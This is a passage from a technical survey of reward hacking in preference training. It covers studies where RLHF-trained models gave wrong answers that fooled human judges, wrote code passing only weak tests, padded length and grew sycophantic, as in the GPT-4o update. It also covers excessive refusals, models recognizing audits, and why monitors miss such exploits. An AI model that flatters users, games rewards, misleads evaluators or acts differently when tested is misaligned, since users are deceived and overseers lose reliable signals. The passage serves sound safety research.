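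| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Longer answers account for nearly all of the reward gain on WebGPT and most of it on RLCD, but less than half on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit. The 2% of WebGPT's gain not due to length is a rough estimate, because answers before and after training differed so much in length that few length bands contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share of the gain not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

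The preference for longer answers was much weaker in the labels than in the trained models. On WebGPT, labellers chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, equivalent to a gap of only 0.23 points. The researchers traced part of the difference to the reward models' training. The models had little confidence about most pairs, and labellers had chosen the longer answer in most of the pairs the models were surest of. The models' most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where labellers had preferred the shorter answer.

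In a second experiment, the researchers dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained with the reward model did. Training for length must have changed more than length, because the judges, which were language models imitating human preferences, did not simply favor longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description to get closer to the target length.

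The experiment did not measure correctness, so it can't show how much of the extra text was padding. It does show that a 58% win rate is compatible with the policy having learned little from the reward model except to write more.

These longer answers were close to the average length of the preference data on Stack (257 tokens, compared with 236), but well above it on WebGPT (230, compared with 169) and RLCD (94, compared with 45). The bias came from familiar answers, but on both WebGPT and Stack, training moved the policy so far that its answers hardly overlapped in length with the starting model's. Most of them therefore fail the part of the definition that concerns the starting model, even if labellers had seen many answers of that length.

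These percentages describe small models from 2023 and should not be applied to current ones. People continued to prefer longer answers for some time. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers Chatbot Arena users preferred averaged 192 words, while the ones they rejected averaged 160. Reward models changed more, since the recent ones that Fein and colleagues tested gave correct solutions lower scores for being long. A policy trained on one of those could become too brief, so a check on length has to look for answers getting shorter as well as longer.

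### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues studied how much biased data it takes to make a policy biased. They started from 71,600 preference pairs, removed every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind, on which a model with no bias toward formatting would choose the formatted version half the time.

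| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

With 200 test pairs, each figure is uncertain by up to 7 points either way, so the first two steps for bold text could be due to chance, but the overall effect is far too large for chance to explain. Adding no more than about 500 pairs turned near-indifference into a strong preference.

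However, the 0.7% figure makes the reward model look more fragile than it is. After the filtering, the added pairs were the only ones that contained any formatting, and they all favoured it, so the training data had 500 pairs that favoured lists and none that went against them. In ordinary preference data, formatted answers win some comparisons and lose others, and 500 one-sided pairs would have to outweigh the losses. The result is most relevant to features that rarely differ between the two answers in a pair, because a few one-sided pairs can then teach a bias however large the whole dataset is.

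In the simplest version of policy training, a reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the policy learned from the best and worst through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-it, already used bold text and lists often. It used them more after training with any of the four reward models, including the one trained without biased pairs, so removing formatted answers from the preference data did not stop the amplification.

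To see the effect more clearly, Zhang and colleagues switched to a starting model with weaker habits and compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each. After the first round of 20,000, the policy was about as biased as the one trained on all 60,000, and the later rounds made it much more so. PPO also produced more bias than one-round DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the added bias to the fresh answers, which let the policy keep finding and exploiting what the reward model scores highly. Another cause in the three-round runs is that they reset the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at the start of each round. If each round reached the exact solution, three rounds would multiply the odds of a rewarded habit by the same factor three times, as if the KL penalty were a third as strong.

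Zhang and colleagues counted formatted answers in the output of Llama-3-8B-it before training and found that they were common. They had deliberately made such answers rare in the preference data, so the experiment falls outside the strict definition of an in-distribution exploit. In the unfiltered data, lists were about 20 times as common as bold text, which appeared in fewer than 2% of answers. With ordinary data, a policy that exploits a reward for lists would therefore stay within the training distribution, but one that exploits a reward for bold text might not. Zhang and colleagues measured only how often the formatting appeared, not whether the answers became less accurate or harder to use.

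### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closest to the full comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They measured correctness and human approval separately, on the same questions, before and after training.

In a reading comprehension task, the model got a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers, and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit supplied the answer key. For the experiment, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the story. Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model built from human ratings of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

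The other task was programming. A solution counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Students in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts did with each other (0.63).

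| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than random guessing.

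Lack of effort doesn't explain the judges' extra errors either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors when evaluating the model's output after training than before. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a policy on true correctness, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

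The examples suggest how the wrong answers became more convincing. The starting model sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other, while the trained model stayed consistent. In programming, the starting model's faulty solutions usually failed a student's first test. The trained model's faulty solutions could pass all of the student's tests, even when they passed fewer of the official tests than the starting model's did. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

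#### A dispute about the reading task

Later work casts doubt on whether this was ordinary preference training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software cut off the stories after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the story.

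A policy in that position can learn to sound right even though it can't learn which answers are correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, the policy chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers. With two options, that strategy is correct about half the time, which would explain why correctness stayed flat.

They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. Chandna and colleagues say that reward hacking had disappeared even with the cut stories, because they count a result as hacking only if the true reward falls. A rising reward with no gain in accuracy is still an exploit in the broader sense, although the cause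 here would be missing information rather than the labellers' tastes.

The original study's first author said that the reward model's view was limited intentionally, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story. This is a weak defence of the set-up, since those judges had other help, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in their rerun, so nobody has measured whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. This gap matters because a model can become more accurate while its errors become harder to catch. The programming result is better supported but still uncertain. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain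 a model on that task.

The study shows that people approved more of the wrong answers from these particular policies, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in a well-built system.

Wen and colleagues also did not show that the misleading answers were typical. The starting model already invented evidence, though its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Persuasive inventions, such as made-up statistics that fit the argument, may have been common or almost absent before training. Finding out would require counting them in the starting model's output and in the preference data. The same is true of programs that pass simple tests but fail harder ones.

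### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of amplified agreement occurred in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

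The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably added to the shift, because it sometimes favours agreement. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

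These are the company's early judgements, and it published no experiment that removes one change at a time. The explanation is still plausible because people who press the buttons are rating answers to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues expect the tilt towards agreement to be largest in that situation.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Results on its standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward, and a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups by agreeing with users will get them in the trial too.

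The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for. OpenAI relied on the positive figures over the testers' impressions. It has since called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

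OpenAI doesn't report how often either version agreed with true claims or with false ones. It also doesn't say how often the same behaviour appeared in the earlier version or in the answers that users had rated. The company expected a subtle update, and its testers found the answers only slightly odd, which fits a shift towards a familiar kind of answer. This evidence is indirect, so the case can't count as a demonstrated in-distribution exploit without those rates.

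### Sycophancy that was there before preference training

Preference training may not fully explain why a released model gives in to its users. As described earlier, Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt, though they largely resisted objections. Their method also shows why the usual measure of sycophancy can be misleading.

They tested models from five families on multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each option. A model's lead is the log-odds of its own answer against the option that a user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested option only if

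push ≥ lead

Suppose a pretrained model scores its answer to a question 1 point above B, and a user's saying "I think the answer is B" shifts the gap by 1.5 points toward B, so the model switches to B. After further training, the gap is 5 points and the same sentence shifts it by 3. The model now keeps its answer, so counting changed answers would suggest that training removed the bias, even though the user's opinion shifts the scores twice as far as before.

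Training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead of a model's own answer by between 2 and 20, depending on the model and the questions. The models therefore changed their answers less often in response to a claim in the prompt, even when the claim carried as much weight as before. Accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four question sets, so the larger leads also protect wrong answers from correction. The released models typically gave their own answer a probability of between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy.

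Merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of attributing it to a professor, so much of that effect was not due to deference. A test of sycophancy therefore needs a neutral mention as a control.

Objecting after the model answered had a different effect. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives neither a reason nor an alternative. In nearly every group of questions, pretrained models abandoned at most 20% of their answers, and they abandoned almost none of their most certain ones. Released models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the user instead named another option, the later versions adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence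 came before the question.

Preference training did not always make this worse. In the Tülu-3 family, the model with only supervised fine-tuning gave in most, and DPO reduced the habit. In OLMo-2, the habit grew at every stage. Both results fit the theory of amplification, in which training strengthens a habit only if the reward favours it. But a developer who compared only the released Tülu-3 with its pretrained base model would have blamed DPO for the habit, although DPO was the one stage that reduced it.

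Other studies that Yao and colleagues cite reached different results. In one, pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers when challenged. In another, the tendency to give in grew mainly during preference training. Some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of testing pretrained models in conversation, which they haven't been trained for. Yao and colleagues had to leave one of their five pretrained models out of this part because it stopped answering with a letter. Their main tests were also limited to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first, and to conversations with a single objection.

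Yao and colleagues' results partly answer the question about typicality. The models already deferred to claims and gave in to objections before preference training, so the training had existing behaviours to amplify. The team did not examine the preference pairs, so it is unknown whether labellers had often seen a model give in.

### Current models

Recent figures on released models help show whether sycophancy is still a problem, but they rarely cover a version from before preference training. The largest comparison is a March 2026 study in *Science*, which Lee (2026) describes in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, drawing on press reports and the paper. Researchers at Stanford gave 11 models real requests for advice and compared the replies with people's. People endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time. According to English-language reports, the models did so 49% more often, which would put their rate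 at about 58%. Lee argues that the difference is 49 percentage points, which would put it at about 88%. That is consistent with the 94% rate for the most agreeable model.

The researchers also used about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum, choosing ones where most commenters had said the writer was at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. This is the more informative figure because siding with the writer was probably wrong in these cases, although most commenters can be mistaken.

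An experiment in the same study helps explain why user ratings failed OpenAI. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. On one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the other group.

Reports differ on whether sycophancy is increasing. Губайловский, in the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes another Stanford study, which followed known weaknesses of language models over several years. Almost half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references, but sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that grew. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5,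 which sets out the model's test results, that it did markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on both sycophancy and invented facts. Both findings can be true, since the first covers many developers over several years and the second covers two models from one company.

The same card records a small increase in replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Training against flattery can evidently go too far, as training against long answers seems to have done in reward models. A test for sycophancy should therefore include users who are right and plans that deserve encouragement.

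Models that give in under pressure also remain a concern. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes work from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected an absurd claim, such as that the Earth is flat, but accepted it after several rounds of insistence. A test with only one objection would have missed this problem. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since then.

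Developers' own scores need caution too, because models increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a judge found signs inside the model that it had recognized a test and that this had affected a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A low rate of sycophancy in such an audit may therefore not match the rate in ordinary conversations.

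## Choosing monitors that can see errors on typical answers

Checking answers for correctness is slow, so during a training run developers rely mostly on automated signals. These include how far the policy has moved, how unusual its answers are, how uncertain the reward model is, and how well it predicts held-out labels. All of these can look normal while an in-distribution exploit spreads.

### When the reward model's error grows

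Let e be the reward model's error on an answer, meaning its score minus the true reward. Let w be the answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the base policy, so an answer that has become three times as likely has w = 3. The covariance formula derived earlier for the rate of agreement also works for e. Over the base policy's answers, this w averages exactly 1, so the formula simplifies to

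average error after training = average error before training + Cov(w, e)

This identity holds for any training method, as long as the trained policy gives only answers that the base policy could also give. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity for the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Their version gives the change in any second reward when training optimizes a first one, and e can be that second reward.

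In the earlier example, 55% of labellers preferred the agreeing answer about the shed, and training at β = 10 raised agreement from 20% to 65% with a KL divergence of only 0.47 nats from the base policy. Suppose the true reward is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. The table compares the earlier example with one in which the user correctly believes that lightning can strike twice. The scores and the base policy's rate of agreement are the same in both.

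| | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of agreement | 20% → 65% | 20% → 65% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Change in average score | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Change in true reward | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Cov(w, e) | +0.54 | −0.36 |

Every answer has the same w in both columns, so a monitor that measures only w gives the same reading for a harmful run and a beneficial one. It is still somewhat useful, because the covariance of w and e can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, so a policy that has hardly moved can't have done much harm. But a movement of 0.47 nats was enough to lose almost half a point of true reward.

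### KL divergence and distance from familiar answers

KL divergence, which averages log w, can limit how far a policy moves in total, but it doesn't measure what the movement achieved. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain in reward at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-N came close to that maximum, while three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short. Two policies at the same KL divergence can therefore have exploited the reward to very different degrees.

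Other alarms measure how unusual each answer is. The best evidence for them comes from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the model for keeping information that predicts the labeller's choice and penalizes it for keeping anything else.

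To find outliers, Miao and colleagues record these numbers for answers from the fine-tuned model that training started from. They calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, and then measure how far a new answer s lies from the mean:

distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The researchers use the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger when the starting model's answers vary little in that direction. If those answers are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so the researchers can flag any answer that lies further out than, for example, 99% of the starting model's answers should. They use the share of flagged answers as their alarm.

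Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far from the starting model's answers, while the trained model's other answers stayed close. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that rise produced a better policy, as judged by GPT-4, than adding a KL penalty did. The method needs InfoRM's compressed representation, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

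However, GPT-4 labeled replies as hacked based on three criteria in its prompt: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far off topic. In one example, a user asks about weird Christmas traditions and gets a reply that ends in a long string of good wishes. In another, a reply about soil for cactuses turns into instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

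Mild sycophancy and confident errors meet none of these criteria. An answer that calmly agrees that the shed is safe is short, direct and on topic, so GPT-4 would count it as normal. One of the 15 datasets, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, but even there the labels record only the three faults. Miao and colleagues praise their own model's answer about how people discovered that the Earth is round as the most comprehensive of four, but it repeats the popular myth that the medieval Church believed the Earth was flat.

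Of the criteria, excessive caution is closest to an in-distribution exploit. Refusals are common in the harmlessness data that trained these reward models, so labellers may well have favoured them. The alarm could still catch refusals because it measures distance from the starting model's answers, not the preference data. It might also detect other habits that labellers liked, if the starting model rarely showed them.

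A habit that the starting model already had is much harder to detect this way. Suppose that one of InfoRM's 128 numbers records whether an answer agrees with the user, that the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and that training leaves the other 127 numbers unchanged. An agreeing answer is then two standard deviations from the mean on that number. Even if training made every answer agree, the share of flagged answers would rise only from 1% to about 1.5%. Averaging that number across answers would reveal the change immediately, but the alarm tests each answer separately.

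### Uncertainty and disagreement between reward models

A reward model's uncertainty seems more promising because it concerns the score itself, and it can reveal errors that come from a lack of data. Developers usually estimate it by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. But if 60% of a million labels favour the agreeing answer about the shed, every model trained on them will score that answer about 0.41 points above the other, so the estimated uncertainty will be low.

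Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how well this kind of uncertainty tracks quality. They trained two reward models with different random seeds on the same labels from a stronger reward model, which also served as the standard of quality. The correlation between uncertainty and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the starting model and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to exploit one of the two reward models.

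The second figure is partly a product of the design, because that policy was rewarded for finding answers that one model scored high and the other low. The first figure is more useful here. The labels in this experiment were correct by construction, so labeller error can't explain why uncertainty failed to identify poor ordinary answers.

#### What ensembles catch

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the most thorough test of reward-model ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but two models with different pretraining seeds picked different best answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

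Averaging the scores of five models removed some of these individual errors. Summaries of Reddit posts selected by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%.

Those win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse. A larger reward model trained on the same labels is therefore a poor monitor, because it can share the errors it is supposed to find.

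Five bad habits survived the ensembles:

- In conversations with an assistant, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- Fewer of those news summaries contained numbers.

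The ensembles failed here because their members rewarded the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy reached answers far from the training data, where all the models extrapolated wrongly in the same direction. That explanation fits the long summaries better than the lists. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so they were already fairly common in the data and labellers had not favoured them. The models seem to have learned the same shortcut without a matching bias in the labels. If they can share such an error, they will also share one that comes directly from the labels.

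#### Why adding members doesn't help

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. In their simplest case, each reward model's error is the sum of a part c that all models share and a part u of its own, and these parts are independent of each other. For J models,

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

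Disagreement doesn't depend on the shared error c. If five models have a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.1, the ensemble's error has a variance of 1.02, but the disagreement is only 0.08. If they instead have no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 1, the ensemble's error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. A developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would get the one with the larger error variance.

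Adding more models hardly helps when their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, five models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to fewer than 1.3.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no statistic computed from an ensemble's scores can detect an error that all its models share. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Five reward models that score agreement 0.41 points higher produce the same numbers whether agreement is that much better or all five share an error. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

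Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result for the trained policy, though they do not test it in training. If the members' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the ideal policy's as the number of members J grows, and the gap shrinks like 1/√J. If the members share a bias, the policy's true reward instead approaches that of a policy trained on the biased average. In the shed example, a larger ensemble would estimate the 0.41-point gap more precisely, and the policy would still learn to agree.

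Models from different developers can share errors too. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school maths. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the collapse. A reader would notice that these late solutions were odd, so the experiment is good evidence of shared errors but not of an exploit that looks like a typical answer.

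### Held-out accuracy

Developers usually check a reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed, labeled set of prompts and answers. The trained policy's own answers form the policy-induced distribution, which gives extra weight to those with high w. The error there can be large even when the average error on the audit distribution is small. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a limit on the possible damage, but it contains a factor that can be as large as β × exp(2 × β × largest score). For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 10, that is almost 5 billion. This is a worst case, but it makes the limit too loose to be useful under strong optimization.

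Accuracy also responds weakly to bad training labels. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

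Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels had been swapped, the chosen answers scored no better than random picks, but the damaged model's own scores still rose as the number of answers grew. So a rising reward curve is not evidence that a reward model has learned anything useful.

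Most of the swaps were random, so the earlier results on random label noise would predict a small effect on accuracy. Wu also left the test labels unswapped, which made the damage easier to detect than it would be in practice. Statistical tests could identify even 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. Few developers have such a reference, though experts can create a small one by relabelling a sample.

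When all labellers share an error, a biased reward model can have higher held-out accuracy than a repaired one. In the earlier case of 100,000 pairs, 60% of the labels on the 5,000 false-belief pairs favour agreement. A reward model that always prefers agreement on those pairs matches 60% of their labels, while one repaired to always prefer correction matches 40%. The repair lowers overall accuracy by one point, so a developer who chooses between the two by held-out accuracy will keep the biased one.

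### Tracking the rates of named features

Even an exploit that produces only typical answers changes how often each kind appears. Developers can therefore pick a feature, such as endorsing a user's false claim, and measure its rate in answers to the same prompts at intervals during training. Eisenstein and colleagues used only a text-matching rule to track how often answers contained lists, and the increase was obvious.

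As in the tests of labellers, about 300 answers per version are enough to detect a ten-point change. The prompts first need sorting by whether they contain a false belief. If only 5% do, a jump in agreement from 20% to 65% on those prompts raises the overall rate by about two points, which is easy to dismiss.

Grading errors usually make a real change look smaller. If the grader correctly flags 80% of agreeing answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a 45-point rise appears as a rise of about 32 points. It is a worse problem if the grader also classifies the false claim as true, because it will then leave those prompts out of the count.

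Checking features can also reveal problems in the reward model before any policy training. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the labels raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.22, but lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

This method finds only what someone has thought to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues identified their five habits by hand before plotting them. Measuring more features helps, but it also produces false alarms. Among 40 features that have not changed, about two will cross the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Developers can recheck the flagged features on fresh prompts.

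A change in a feature is also not necessarily a fault. When w is the same for all answers with the feature, and the same for all answers without it, as in the shed example,

Cov(w, e) = change in the feature's rate × difference in average error between answers with and without it

Counting gives only the first of the two factors. Agreement rises by 45 points in both columns of the table at the start of this section, but the difference in error is +1.2 when the user is wrong and −0.8 when the user is right, so counting agreeing answers can't distinguish the two cases. The same doubt applies to the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

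### Comparing scores with verified correctness

Measuring the error requires a way to check answers that doesn't depend on the labellers, such as the answer keys and software tests mentioned earlier. Developers can then plot the average reward alongside the share of correct answers during training. Rentschler and Roberts could see the collapse because they had the answers to the maths problems, whereas the reward curve alone would have looked like steady progress.

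Experts need to check a random sample of the current policy's answers to each kind of prompt. If they read only answers flagged by an outlier alarm, they will rarely see errors in typical-looking answers. It also helps to compare the scores of right and wrong answers to the same prompt. If the wrong ones score as high as the right ones, there is no reason to expect further training on those prompts to improve correctness.

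When checking is automatic, developers can estimate the damage before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest scoring the base policy's answers with both the candidate reward model and a trusted quality measure. The covariance between the two scores then predicts how much true reward training on each candidate would gain. Their estimates usually stabilized with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, although strong optimization needs more. Software tests can practically check that many answers, but it is far too many for experts to read.

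A small amount of verified information can help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This went beyond monitoring because it changed the reward itself. In school maths the right answer is a single number, and it is unknown whether so little verified information would be enough in other domains.

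The verifier used as the source of truth can also make mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that its random mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models, because a single wrong verdict makes every model appear wrong. If the real shared error has a variance of 0.1 and the verifier's mistakes have a variance of 0.5, the apparent shared error has a variance of 0.6. They correct for this by measuring the models' errors against two separate verifiers and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels the verifiers' independent mistakes. This fails if the verifiers share errors with each other or with the reward models, so an expert paired with a software test is a better choice than two similar language models.

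Correctness is also only part of the true reward. Checking against an answer key won't reveal padding or needless flattery in a correct answer, and much personal advice has no answer key. In these cases, developers need to measure how often particular features appear in answers and have people carefully judge whether a change is an improvement.

### Monitors and the errors they detect

| Monitor | Strange answers that the labels never covered | Error of a single reward model | Random label noise | Error shared by all labellers, on typical answers |
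|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar answers | Often, with a suitable representation such as InfoRM's | Only if it leads to strange answers | No | No |
| KL divergence | Shows movement, not harm | Shows movement, not harm | No | Shows movement, which may be small |
| Reward-model uncertainty | Often | Sometimes | Partly, when labels are few | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes, unless the models extrapolate alike | Yes | Partly, when labels are few | No |
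| Held-out accuracy | No, because the test has no such answers | Only if it affects ordinary pairs | Weakly | No, and it can favour the biased model |
| Rates of named features | Yes, if someone has named the feature | Yes, if someone has named the feature | Rarely | Yes, if someone has named the feature, but not whether the change is a fault |
| Verified correctness | Yes, if the answers become less accurate | Yes, if the answers become less accurate | As a smaller gain from training | Yes, where an independent check exists |

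## Removing a bias from the reward and checking that it is gone

A developer who finds that a reward model favours length or agreement can correct the score, the model's internal activations or the training pairs. Each repair needs a way to detect the bias, and detection errors limit how well the repair works. A repair can also remove the bias it targets but make something else worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual tests of reward models cannot rule this out.

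### Subtracting a penalty from the score

The simplest repair for length charges a fixed price per token:

repaired score = r − λ × (tokens / 100)

Choosing λ is hard because some long answers deserve their high scores. The relation between length and score may also be nonlinear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* found that scores rose steadily with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes dipped among the longest. Its method trains a small network to predict the score from length alone, then trains the reward model to fit the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. The reward model became less accurate on pairs where labellers had preferred the longer answer and more accurate on the rest. The paper attributes the loss to the model no longer being able to use length as a shortcut. That is plausible, but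 some of those longer answers may have been better, and accuracy against the original labels can't show how many.

For agreement, the penalty applies only to prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and only to answers that endorse it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement on such a prompt:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

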